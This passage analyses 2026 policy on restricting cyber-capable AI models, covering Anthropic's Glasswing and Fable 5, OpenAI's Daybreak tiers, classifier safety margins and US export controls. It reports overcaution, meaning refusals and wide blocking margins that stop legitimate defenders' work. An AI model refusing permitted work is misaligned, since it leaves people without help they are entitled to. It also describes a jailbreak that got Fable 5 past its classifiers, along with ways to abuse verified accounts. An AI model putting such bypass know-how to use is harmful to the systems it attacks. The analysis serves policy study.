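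False alarms are another difficulty. After a reader's challenge, Fort gave six of the models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, three times each. In 12 of the 18 runs, the model reported a flaw that was no longer there. Such errors matter little when someone has already picked out the right function, but a large program can have tens of thousands of functions. A model that wrongly flagged 1% of 50,000 sound functions would produce 500 false reports for someone to check.

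Fort acknowledges that his experiments do not show that open models can find and exploit such a flaw on their own. He argues that the system around the model matters more than the model itself, because it narrows the search and filters out mistakes. AISLE's own record supports this argument better than the small-model tests do. Before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AISLE's system had found all 12 flaws repaired in one security release of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. But building such a system takes expertise that most criminals lack, whereas Anthropic's engineers only had to give Mythos Preview a short request.

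The case for withholding the model rests more on its ability to build exploits than on its ability to find flaws. Semgrep's *Mythos* calls exploit generation the model's biggest advance, and Fort asked his models only to reason about exploits, not to build a working one. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a security tester, cites ExploitBench, a test with 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Mythos Preview built exploits that took full control for 16 to 18 of the flaws, compared with one or two for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

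Another objection was based on GPT-5.5. In May, Schneier on Security's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) pointed out that UK AISI had found the two models comparable and that anyone could use OpenAI's. The comparisons didn't cover everything that worried Anthropic, which weakens the argument that releasing Mythos Preview would have added little risk. Some of the early ones used the weaker version of Mythos Preview, and most measured the ability to break into networks or reproduce known flaws. The public version of GPT-5.5 also had strict safeguards, and Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI gave versions with fewer safeguards only to vetted defenders.

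Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests, most of them about building exploits, into an index and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI could not tell how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws, because Glasswing also sharply increased spending on the search. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as many attempts.

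If so, withholding Mythos Preview mainly denied attackers a quick way to turn flaws into working attacks, and the defenders left out of Glasswing lost less than it seemed. Carlini and colleagues advised these defenders to start searching for flaws with Opus 4.6, and thought it could find hundreds in software that nobody had yet checked with AI.

### Whether Anthropic had other motives

Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a program that transfers data between computers, expected a long list of flaws when Mythos Preview checked his code. It found one, of low severity. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* quotes him calling the model "an amazingly successful marketing stunt." Fort adds in the discussion below that essay that AISLE later found six more flaws in the same version of curl.

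The essay replies that curl is one of the most thoroughly examined programs in the world and has fewer points of attack than a browser. Mythos Preview found 271 of the 423 security flaws that Firefox's developers fixed in April. The two results are compatible because a model can be very useful on a large, complicated program but add little where other tools have already found most of the flaws.

Several participants in this dispute had commercial interests. Anthropic gained publicity and customers from its claims, AISLE sells a competing product, and the essay reports that Bruce Schneier, a prominent security expert who relied on AISLE's tests, appears to be an adviser to the company. Anthropic's central claim about exploits nevertheless held up in outside testing. UK AISI and Epoch AI, which had no competing product, both found that Mythos Preview was a real advance. Despite its headline,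 The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* notes that even the two replication efforts it covered did not dispute the model's overall performance.

Another suspicion is that Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone. The evidence is thin. *Small open LLMs replicate Claude Mythos bug hunts*, a brief summary of press coverage, cites a *Financial Times* report that shortages were delaying a wider release. A shortage would give Anthropic a reason to limit the number of customers or charge more. It would not explain why the company chose organisations by the importance of their software, but Anthropic may have acted because of both a shortage and caution, much as OpenAI had mixed reasons for restricting GPT-3.

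### Who chose the partners, and the expansion in June

Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* objects that a single company was deciding which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first. This objection would hold even if everything Anthropic claimed were true. The company's staff, money and knowledge are limited, so it will miss things, and the people who depend on an overlooked hospital or power grid had no say. The choice also affected competition, because CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products and could use a model that their smaller rivals could not.

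Anthropic partly agrees. It wrote in April that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might be ideal for such work in the medium term. But no such body existed, and setting one up would have used some of the time defenders were supposed to gain. The company could have answered more of the criticism by publishing its criteria at the start and letting organisations appeal when it turned them down.

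The US government also wanted some influence over who got access. Anthropic had been discussing the model's abilities with American officials since before the announcement. In early May Axios relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the White House had urged Anthropic not to give more organisations access because of national security concerns. This apparently put the White House at odds with the critics who had complained that too few organisations were getting protection. According to the report, the White House did not order Anthropic to comply, so the company still had the final say.

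On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the programme would add about 150 organisations to the first 50 or so. The expansion followed several weeks of work with partners, the security industry and the US government. Anthropic does not say whether the White House had changed its mind. The new group covered more than 15 countries and brought in industries such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a report that these countries were friendly to the United States and included France, India, Japan and South Korea.

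This time Anthropic explained what the partners had in common. It said that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each partner also had to meet security requirements before getting access. Selecting partners by the potential harm of an attack favours suppliers of widely used software. This is an efficient way to protect many people, but a single hospital would rarely qualify.

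By then the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would eventually need the most advanced cyber tools, and it expected many other AI companies to have similar models within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Keeping access narrow for long would therefore leave most defenders unprepared when attackers got such a model elsewhere.

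Anthropic would not release Claude Mythos Preview more widely until it had robust safeguards against cyber misuse. In April it planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first. On 2 June it wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet made good enough safeguards. One week later it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview.

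Anthropic may have finished the work in that week, or it may never have decided how good the safeguards had to be. The design of Fable 5 suggests a third explanation, that Anthropic settled for much less precise safeguards. It had said the difficulty was making safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough not to get in the way of defenders. Fable 5 hands requests for help with hacking to a weaker model, even when they come from defenders.

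## February to August 2026: access graded by identity and purpose

Anthropic picked the organisations admitted to Project Glasswing. In 2026, OpenAI instead sold most of its cyber-capable models to the public with the dangerous functions blocked, then unblocked some of those functions for users who could show who they were and what they wanted to do.

An application process can reach defenders missing from a closed list, such as a volunteer who maintains a small program that thousands of companies use. But a mistake in judging applicants may give a powerful tool to someone the developer would never have invited.

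### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started its programme on 5 February, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having High cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". A programmer trying to fix the code and an intruder trying to break into it would type the same words, so a filter that checks only the request has to block both or neither.

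Individuals who passed an automated identity check faced fewer blocks on dual-use work. Research teams that needed more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only group. OpenAI still prohibited verified users from stealing data, creating or spreading malware, and testing systems destructively or without permission.

On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) set out plans to give trusted access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Users who gave more evidence about their work could apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer requests and can analyse a compiled program without its source code. OpenAI promised clear, objective criteria for access, saying it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Axios' *OpenAI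 opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from limiting what models can do to checking who uses them.

OpenAI's highest tier of access, however, remained nearly as selective as Anthropic's programme. GPT-5.4-Cyber went first to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of its successor. According to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026), the preview was for vetted defenders responsible for critical infrastructure, which is similar to how Anthropic chose its partners. The programmes differed more in what they offered everyone else, because defenders without an invitation could still get some access from OpenAI under the existing rules.

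### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

In May, OpenAI launched Daybreak, a wider programme of models and tools for defenders (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program*, 2026). Daybreak took its admission rules from Trusted Access. On 10 August, OpenAI divided the programme into two tiers (OpenAI, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026).

The tiers correspond to two layers of protection. Classifiers outside the model screen requests, and OpenAI also trained the model to refuse some of them. Daybreak Blue removes the classifiers from GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model. Daybreak Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and to be better at finding zero-day vulnerabilities and building exploits. OpenAI tested how often each version responded to advanced requests, such as how to chain exploits or bypass a login.

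| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary customer | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue makes almost no difference to this kind of work. OpenAI intends it for tasks such as analysing malware, investigating break-ins and checking fixes, which the test did not measure. One of OpenAI's sample requests was for a tool that bypasses the prompts protecting saved passwords on a Mac and decrypts the browser's cookies. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. A professional tester might need such a tool to show a client what could be stolen, but a thief could use it equally well.

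The tiers may differ more in which requests the models refuse than in what the models can do. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on one of OpenAI's tests of exploit building, but Sol with Blue access did best on a harder one, ExploitBench, at the standard length. Blue users may therefore get considerable help with exploits whenever the model does not identify a request as one to refuse.

According to OpenAI's help pages, an individual applicant must be an adult with a paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the identity check includes a government ID. Organisations may have to describe their security capabilities, their planned work and the account they will use. Red requires separate approval and stronger verification, and individuals cannot apply for it. OpenAI also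 weighs an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is hard to reconcile with the objective criteria it promised in April.

Approved users may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and may not give their own customers access to Daybreak unless OpenAI approves them as partners. OpenAI monitors use of the programme. In April it warned that permissive models might be unavailable to customers who do not let it retain any data, or who use its models through another company's platform, because it would have less information about who was using the models and why.

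Users can lose access without misusing anything. OpenAI withdraws an individual's approval if the account no longer has a qualifying security key. Registering a new key does not restore access, because the user has to verify their identity again and OpenAI may still refuse. Support staff cannot overrule a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI once removed access from a group of Blue users because of a fault in its verification process. It apologised but told them to reapply, without guaranteeing approval. A developer that can cut off users quickly also needs a way to correct its mistakes, and this procedure leaves most of that work to the user.

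### GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI applied a stricter version of the same idea to biology. On 16 April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced a model for biology and drug discovery, initially available to selected business customers in the United States. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that the first customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. It also notes researchers' warnings that models trained on biological data could help someone design a dangerous pathogen.

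According to The Decoder, to qualify, an organisation must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against abuse, and limit the model to approved users in secure, managed environments. In September OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide.

These conditions rely on the institution rather than the person. A university or drug company already has people who oversee research and can notice when a colleague does something odd, while an individual working alone does not. The stricter rule suits the greater possible harm in biology, but it depends on the institution's controls working, and OpenAI cannot easily inspect them from outside.

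### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic started its own verification programme with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. It had planned to test safeguards on a less dangerous model before releasing anything like Mythos to the public, and Opus 4.7 was that model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* reports that Anthropic had also experimented with reducing the model's cyber skills during training.

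Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes the early programme. Anthropic blocked prohibited uses and high-risk dual uses, both of which it only monitored in Glasswing, but professionals could apply for free to have the high-risk dual uses unblocked. Anthropic aimed to answer within two business days. Members had to let Anthropic retain their data, and customers who bought Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Vertex AI could not join, whatever their purpose.

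The early programme covered only the Opus and Sonnet models. A defender outside Glasswing could use it to unlock Opus, but not the cyber skills of Fable 5. Anthropic changed this in October, when it extended the programme to Mythos and divided it into three tiers, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, responding to break-ins, confirming reported flaws | Individuals and organisations | No default limit |
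| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests and exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | Up to 25 |

Applicants for the lowest tier verify their identity and describe their work. For Red Team Access, an organisation must also state that it runs background checks and controls its staff's devices, and supply evidence Anthropic can check independently. A security firm can offer a professional accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm with neither must instead supply a business registration at least a year old, proof that it has at least two certified testers, and a recent report, contract or client reference.

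Anthropic published more of its reasons for refusing access than it had for Glasswing. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* mentions the risk that a government could compel an organisation to hand over its access. It also says Anthropic will be more cautious towards firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. The same page moves existing members of Glasswing, which was a closed list, into the top tier of the graded system without a new review for current models.

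Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. An applicant who fails can try again after seven days.

### How Fable 5 separates public from restricted use

Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same model, only the safeguards stop Fable 5's users from using the model's hacking skills. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on these safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

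Fable's classifiers block clearly harmful cyber requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as looking for security flaws. They also block a band of probably harmless requests, which Anthropic calls the "safety margin".

Because of the margin, small classifier errors near the boundary are more likely to block a harmless request than to let a harmful one through. The margin also limits the harm from minor jailbreaks, because a user who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only material that Anthropic had blocked out of caution. A narrow jailbreak gets through the whole margin and unlocks one harmful task, while a universal jailbreak unlocks an entire class of them.

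Anthropic made Fable 5's margin much larger than any earlier model's. It knew this would frustrate users, but accepted the errors so it could offer the model's other abilities widely. After the June dispute over a jailbreak, it added a classifier that interrupts harmless coding and debugging even more often.

Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests, so users often still get useful help, and a mistaken block does less harm than a refusal would. Attackers get this help too, but only as much as Opus 4.8's abilities and safeguards allow. This is reasonable as long as the weaker model adds little to what attackers can already get elsewhere.

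Anthropic's 30-day record of Fable 5 traffic is a backstop for attacks that the classifiers miss because someone has split them into innocent-looking pieces.

### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Even an accurate classifier blocks far more harmless requests than malicious ones if few people are malicious. Suppose that users send 1,000,000 security requests, of which 0.1% are malicious. The classifier catches 99% of these and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. **These figures are invented for illustration.**

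| | Malicious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Blocked | 990 | 19,980 |
| Answered | 10 | 979,020 |

Under 5% of the 20,970 requests the classifier blocks are malicious. If the developer closed an account after every block, it would penalize users for about 20 benign requests for each malicious one. A block is therefore too weak as evidence to accuse a user, but it is a good reason to hand the request to a weaker model or look more closely.

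A wider safety margin makes the ratio worse. If a stricter setting blocks 99.9% of malicious requests but also 5% of harmless ones, it blocks nine more malicious requests and 29,970 more harmless ones. That is 3,330 more harmless requests blocked for each additional malicious one. A developer could still think this worthwhile if one of the nine might shut down a hospital.

Verification helps by lowering the share of requests that are malicious. Suppose that share is only 0.01% among verified users. Out of a million of their requests, the original classifier would block 99 malicious ones and 19,998 harmless ones, or about 200 harmless requests for each malicious one. Removing the blocks for this group would spare defenders many wrongful refusals but let 99 more malicious requests through. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage those 99 could do and whether monitoring would catch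 them afterwards.

In practice, the mistakes fall mostly on defenders, rather than evenly as in the example. A penetration tester, whose normal work looks like an attack, may be blocked every hour, while a web designer may never be. Attackers can also rephrase a request until it passes, whereas the 99% in the example is fixed.

### Defenders' complaints and the developers' answers

By August many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*. OpenAI's figures support this, since even GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model built for vetted professionals, completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests. OpenAI presented GPT-5.6-Cyber as its answer to researchers who had met persistent refusals. The model helped organisations with Red access but not individuals, who could get only Blue.

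OpenAI later excluded its strongest models from Blue's exemptions as well. By November, Blue members met fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but got only the public version of GPT-6 Astra unless their organisation also had Red approval. OpenAI also required Red approval for fewer refusals on the newer GPT-6.2 models, and a further approval on top of Red for its new specialist model, GPT-6 Cyber.

Some researchers told TechCrunch that Blue's limits left them worse off than attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. The limits deny defenders the head start that justified restricting the strongest models, but they do not give attackers a better tool, because defenders can use the same open-weight models.

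Anthropic acknowledges that it will sometimes reject eligible applicants and that approved users may still be blocked from legitimate work. It offers an appeal form for both. One applicant, a researcher who writes the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026), was blocked one morning and approved within three hours, and thought the block was justified. The researcher got the impression that Anthropic looked for public work tied to a specific organisation, such as published research or a security firm with customers. This single case doesn't show how applicants without such a record fared.

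In its February, April and August announcements, OpenAI did not report how many applicants it had turned down or how many verified users it had caught misusing their access. Without these numbers, outsiders cannot tell whether the checks are too strict or too loose.

### What an identity check can establish

A passport shows who someone is, but not what they intend to do. OpenAI's rules make purpose even harder to judge, because whether an intrusion is legitimate depends on the system owner's agreement, which the model usually has no access to. The GTG-1002 operators claimed to work for security firms, and a state could set up a real firm with real certificates. Identity checks are more useful for deterrence, since a criminal who has shown a passport is easier to trace and cannot simply open another account after a ban.

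Deterrence fails if the person using the account is not the person who passed the check. Axios' *OpenAI gives users option to ditch passwords* (2026) reports that researchers found allegedly stolen login details for 20 million ChatGPT accounts circulating online. A verified account would be worth more to a thief than an ordinary one. OpenAI therefore announced that individual Daybreak members would need physical security keys from 1 September, then gave existing members until 1 October. Nobody can copy the login secret off such a key, and OpenAI disables passwords and text-message codes for these accounts.

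A physical key protects sign-in, but it does not help if an intruder takes over a computer that is already signed in or steals an API key, the code a program uses to identify itself to the service. Anthropic required Defense Access members to replace API keys at least every seven days and planned to stop accepting them from that tier on 15 December. Someone with a stolen key could still do a lot of damage in a week because agents work quickly.

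Insiders are harder to guard against because they are authorised to sign in, and a company's approval is weak evidence that each employee can be trusted. Anthropic's limits of 75 and 25 users in the upper tiers reduce the number of people it has to trust, and organisations can add only members of the team named in the application. But the organisations themselves attest that they have done the background checks. In the lowest tier, an approval on Anthropic's Team plan applies to every user in the organisation, including people who do no security work. Only monitoring is likely to catch a dishonest employee, and it has to distinguish authorised attacks from unauthorised ones without information about what the client agreed to.

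Independent researchers may be skilled and honest but have no employer to vouch for them. Both companies admit them only to the lowest tier, so a person who finds flaws for rewards cannot get the same help with exploits as someone doing identical work for a firm. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions, regardless of what a researcher can prove.

There are reasons to favour firms, which have contracts, managed computers, a reputation to lose and a named officer whom Anthropic can hold responsible. But some of the evidence Anthropic accepts has little to do with these advantages. For example, a security firm can support its application for Red Team Access with a recent public credit for discovering a flaw, but an independent researcher with the same credit cannot apply.

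## June to September 2026: the US government intervenes

Until June 2026, developers had the final say over who could use their models. The White House had urged Anthropic not to expand Project Glasswing, but Anthropic was free to refuse. On 2 June President Donald Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to show the government their strongest models before release. Ten days later his Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, imposed export controls, and Anthropic shut down two models it had just launched.

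### The executive order of 2 June

Trump's order, published in full in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests for how well AI models can hack. The agencies also had to set the level at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, makes the final decision but must first consult the National Cyber Director and other officials.

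The agencies had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. A participating developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before offering the model to "trusted partners", organisations that get it early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together.

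The 30 days in the order come before a model's release to partners, although many summaries describe them as a wait before public release. The order does not limit how long a model may then stay with those partners, so the public could wait much longer than a month. The order also covers only hacking, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would not qualify.

Trump expressly declined to create a licensing system. Section 3 ends by stating that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But this disclaimer applies only to Section 3, and a later clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws, so the Commerce Department kept its power over exports.

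Earlier drafts of the order were stricter. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that a draft Trump walked away from in May had a 90-day window, and that an early, unsigned draft would have made vetting mandatory.

The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model will qualify, because the criteria are secret. The public also cannot comment on the criteria, as it usually can on federal standards. Secrecy has some justification, since a developer that knew the test questions could tune a model to score just below the threshold. The NSA probably knows more about real cyberattacks than a civilian standards body does, but foreign developers may hesitate to give an unreleased model to an American spy agency, and their governments may object.

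The order does not penalize developers that choose not to take part. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, warn that these developers could still be at a disadvantage when seeking government contracts, federal cybersecurity resources or a place among the trusted partners. Ropes & Gray expect that if most large developers join, taking part may become the standard for judging those that don't.

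The order also responds to a complaint that small organisations could not get into Glasswing. Trump told the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

### Eighteen days under export controls

The government had examined Fable 5 before Anthropic launched it on 9 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that American officials, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said the government had approved the release.

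At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes his demand that Anthropic get a licence before transferring the models to another country or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. This included foreigners on Anthropic's staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations. Because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, it disabled both models for everyone that day.

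Lutnick's letter cited as its legal ground the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, but it gave no technical details. Anthropic understood that the immediate cause was a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had reported, which got around Fable 5's safeguards and let them use the model to identify software flaws. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration complained that Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem. Anthropic wrote on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

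The shutdown also affected companies that had built Fable 5 into their own software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised them to trace every internal tool and automated agent that might send requests to the models. It said the order was the first known case in which the US had used export controls against a particular frontier model.

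Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the controls. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list at any time.

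So Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back before Fable 5. This makes sense if the government cared mainly about who had the model, because officials could check a short list of American organisations but not Fable's millions of users. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Foreign members of Glasswing waited longer because Anthropic was still coordinating their access to Mythos 5 with the government.

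### Whether the jailbreak justified the shutdown

Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model.

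If these results are right, what Amazon found added almost no risk, because anyone who wanted that help could already get it elsewhere, even from a model they could download. Anthropic also argued that recalling every product that had a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases, because every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses.

However, the tests compared models only on the flaws in the report, which Anthropic itself called simple. They therefore don't show whether the same technique would have worked for harder tasks that only a Mythos-class model can do. Anthropic says it would not have, and that the technique got past Fable 5's classifiers only for routine defensive work that they block out of caution. An outsider would need Amazon's report and access to the model to check this.

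Nearly everything the public knows about the jailbreak comes from Anthropic, which wanted to regain the use of its best product. The company also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the safeguards from before and after the dispute and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, CAISI's assessment is the best evidence against the shutdown, because it comes from the department that ordered the shutdown.

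The administration has given a much less detailed account. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, testified to a House committee. S&P Global (2026) reports that a member asked him about a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would not confirm the report. He said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. He pointed to CAISI as the body that makes such assessments but gave no results.

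The fear of foreign intelligence services also does not depend on Amazon's finding. A spy could sign up for Fable 5 under a false identity, much as the operators of GTG-1002 did with Claude Code, and might have a better jailbreak that nobody has reported. But that is true of any strong model sold to the public, so it does not explain why the government approved Fable 5 and then stopped it three days later.

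Before the government lifted the controls, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The pressure therefore produced a fix, though for a problem that Anthropic considered minor. On the public evidence, the jailbreak gave the government good reason to demand an explanation and a repair, but not to cut off every foreign user. The government may have had better evidence that it did not release.

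### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate how severe a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Its proposal of 30 June scores each jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts |
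| Breadth | It works only for narrow targets | It works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is widely known and available online |

Capability gain and breadth measure what an attacker gets from a jailbreak, while the other criteria measure how soon it could cause harm outside a laboratory. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low for capability gain, because weaker models could do the same work, and low for breadth, because it unlocked one kind of task. Anthropic says less about how much effort the technique took or how easily others could have found it.

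A scale like this would have helped on 12 June, because officials who thought the jailbreak was serious would have had to say whether they disputed the comparison with weaker models or thought the technique worked more broadly. But Anthropic's outline gave no rule for combining the scores and no score at which a government should act. It described only the most severe class, which would include a jailbreak that criminals are already using to cripple power grids or banks. Anthropic would start deploying countermeasures against a jailbreak in this class as soon as it had confirmed the severity.

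The capability gain criterion has the usual weakness of marginal risk measures, since the same jailbreak will score lower each year as public models improve. The ease of weaponisation criterion may also become outdated quickly, because it counts the need for many retries as a sign of low severity, but a criminal can have an agent retry overnight.

The companies drafting the scale would also use it to grade their own products. CAISI or UK AISI could score the most serious cases instead, at least where the developer and the person who found the jailbreak disagree. Anthropic did open a programme for outside researchers to submit suspected jailbreaks, and promised to tell the government quickly about significant ones.

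When the controls ended, Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, lend them technical staff during the tests, and provide computing power for their research. Some of this extended work that Anthropic had been doing with the government for nearly two years.

### GPT-5.6 and the customers the government cleared

While Fable 5 was offline, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6. Two White House offices asked the company to give it first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick spoke with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,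 on 24 June and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the controls on Mythos 5. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that, as part of the approval process, OpenAI sent the government the names of customers and the government gave feedback. OpenAI did not publish the names. It released the model to the public on 9 July.

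OpenAI's framework did not require the delay. In OpenAI's tests on Firefox and Chrome, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, found the beginnings of exploits but did not produce a working one, so OpenAI concluded that Sol had not reached the Critical level. The framework allows a model at the High level to go on sale with sufficient safeguards. OpenAI also planned two more weeks of testing by people before the general launch, so the government's request may account for only part of the delay.

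OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, and some evidence supports this. Nobody ordered it to limit the release, and according to Axios' source, it had been working with the administration on the launch since before the action against Anthropic. It also expected something in return, since it described the preview as the best route to wider availability within weeks.

Yet the government had just shown what it could do to a company it thought was not taking a problem seriously. When officials made their request, Anthropic's best models had been offline for almost two weeks. Asked later how the government could get the next developer to come forward, Kessler said companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in the executive order.

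OpenAI could legally have refused, but it could not easily calculate the risk of doing so. If companies that skip a voluntary review can expect export controls, the review works much like the licensing that Trump's order disclaims. As RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* puts it, "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded." The process also went further than the order, which provided for developers and the government to select partners together under a future framework. OpenAI instead needed the government to clear its customers before that framework existed.

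### Who should be able to stop a release

Nearly everyone in this dispute thought the government should have some role. Altman wrote that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to TechCentral. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent, fair process set by law and based on technical facts. The administration prefers a voluntary route, with its existing powers in reserve. Kessler told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

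Critics think this approach amounts to an unacknowledged licensing system. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. Both have a point, because in June two companies needed the government's permission to serve their customers and neither could look up the conditions for getting it.

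The administration's legal position was weak in the Anthropic case. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick relied on a 2018 law about emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation about items that certain countries' military intelligence services might obtain. Applying these to Fable 5 raised several problems:

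- A customer who uses Fable 5 receives answers, while the model stays on the provider's computers. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had taken the view that remote use of software is not an export.
- Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it.
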